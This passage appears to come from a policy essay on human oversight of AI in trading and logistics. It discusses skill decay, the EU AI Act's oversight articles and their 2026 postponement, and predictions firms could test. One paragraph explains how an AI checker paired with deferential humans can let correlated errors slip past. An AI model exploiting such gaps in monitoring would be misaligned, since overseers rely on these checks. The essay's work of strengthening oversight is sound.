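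Regulators and managers did resist in trading and logistics. The SEC banned unchecked access to exchanges, European regulators made kill switches compulsory, and Amazon managers got an engineer to switch enforcement off. But they were reacting to losses or nuisances they could see. At AccComp nobody resisted, because nobody knew anything was wrong. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest where the harm is obvious, and weaker for a gradual loss of skill.

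But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which would weaken the resistance. Europe's recent decision to delay its rules on human oversight could be an early example, though it also has a more mundane explanation.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has two articles on human oversight of "high-risk" systems. *Article 14* applies to providers, the companies that supply a system, and *Article 26* applies to deployers, the organisations that use it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them.

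The table compares the two articles with the four parts of oversight capacity.

| Part | What Articles 14 and 26 require |
|---|---|
| Detect | Overseers can monitor the system and spot anomalies, and are aware of automation bias |
| Diagnose | They understand the system's abilities and limits and can interpret its output |
| Intervene | They can disregard, override or stop it; the deployer suspends it if it may present a risk |
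| Carry on | Nothing beyond bringing the system to a halt in a safe state |

Neither article requires a manual fallback or a minimum amount of unaided practice. The provider decides which oversight measures a system needs, and the deployer is free to organise its staff to carry them out. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address the causes of automation bias in a system's design and context. For example, a provider can warn people that they may trust the system too much, but it can't stop a warehouse from giving them ten seconds for each decision.

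Most trading and stock-control software also seems to fall outside these articles. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says that the Act lists eight areas in which systems can be high-risk because of their use. These include employment, but not trading or stock control. The employment area includes systems that allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor workers' performance. A program that moved pickers around because of their individual speed would probably count, but one that only calculated how many pickers each station needed might not.

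A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, clarifies that software intended solely to improve efficiency or performance doesn't qualify.

The same amendment postponed both articles until 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so a warehouse that installs one in 2026 could avoid the rules for years. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. The amendment also softened a general duty on AI literacy. Firms must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

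The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it still updates. Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that politicians also spoke of protecting Europe's competitiveness, and she thinks they merely bought themselves time. The delay therefore fits the prediction that competition weakens oversight rules, but the missing standards alone could have caused it.

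Ben Green raised a more basic doubt about laws of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things the evidence suggests they mostly can't do. He concluded that such policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for bad algorithms. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

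Green was writing about governments, and "can't" is too strong for some of the firms described here. Car-parts buyers improved on the software's output for new products, and Citigroup's trader recognised an absurd position. Both could check the machine's output against their own knowledge. Green's proposal would fit the AI Act well, because a firm can meet a requirement for competence and training on paper without ever testing whether its overseers find errors.

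### Predictions that firms and regulators could check

If an AI agent takes over a whole task and its overseers get no unaided practice, they will probably become worse at finding its errors within a few years. Recruits may never become as good as their predecessors. A firm could check this by testing its staff every year without the AI, and by comparing recruits after two years in the job with earlier recruits at the same stage. The evidence for a decline is fairly good and comes mainly from pilots and AccComp, but the timescale is a guess. The prediction could also be wrong if staff follow the agent's work closely enough to keep learning from it.

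Logistics firms that hold no drills will probably handle outages less well as their older planners retire. The decline would show up as a fall in the share of normal volume that a site can ship using paper instead of software, tested the same way every few years. If the share drops sharply whenever one veteran sits out the test, the firm already depends too heavily on that person.

Where AI repairs the software as well as running the work, engineers will probably protect firms less than they did in trading. To test this, a firm could record after each serious incident whether its own staff found the cause, how long they took, and whether they needed help from the vendor or another AI. If the share of faults diagnosed in-house fell over time, and the faults hadn't become harder to diagnose, that would support the prediction.

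Mistakes will probably also go unnoticed for longer as agents take on work whose results appear slowly. Chan and colleagues suggest recording defects and how long people take to discover them. A firm would also have to examine a random sample of decisions that staff had accepted, to avoid counting only the faults that someone noticed. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides, which the sample would help to interpret. If the override rate falls, few errors in the sample suggest that the system has improved, while many suggest that staff have stopped looking.

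A firm that checks one AI with a similar AI may be less safe than its test scores imply. If the checker misses 20% of planted errors and people miss 30%, about 6% should get past both, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If 15% get past both, either the checker and the people tend to miss the same kinds of errors or the people are deferring to the checker. Testing people without the checker would show which.

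If a regulator inspects only documents, the documents will probably improve before the skill does, as seems to have happened with trading firms' self-assessments. The regulator could test the skill directly by asking staff at a few firms with excellent paperwork to diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

If competition leads firms to cut oversight, they should cut it most where customers reward speed or low prices and can't see the cuts. A regulator could collect data on the hours staff spend on checking and practice, then see whether those hours fall after a close rival automates. If they fall just as quickly at firms with weak rivals, ordinary cost-cutting is the better explanation. A rule requiring practice at every firm would be another test. Firms that had cut practice reluctantly should welcome the rule, while those that never valued the skill would probably do the minimum.
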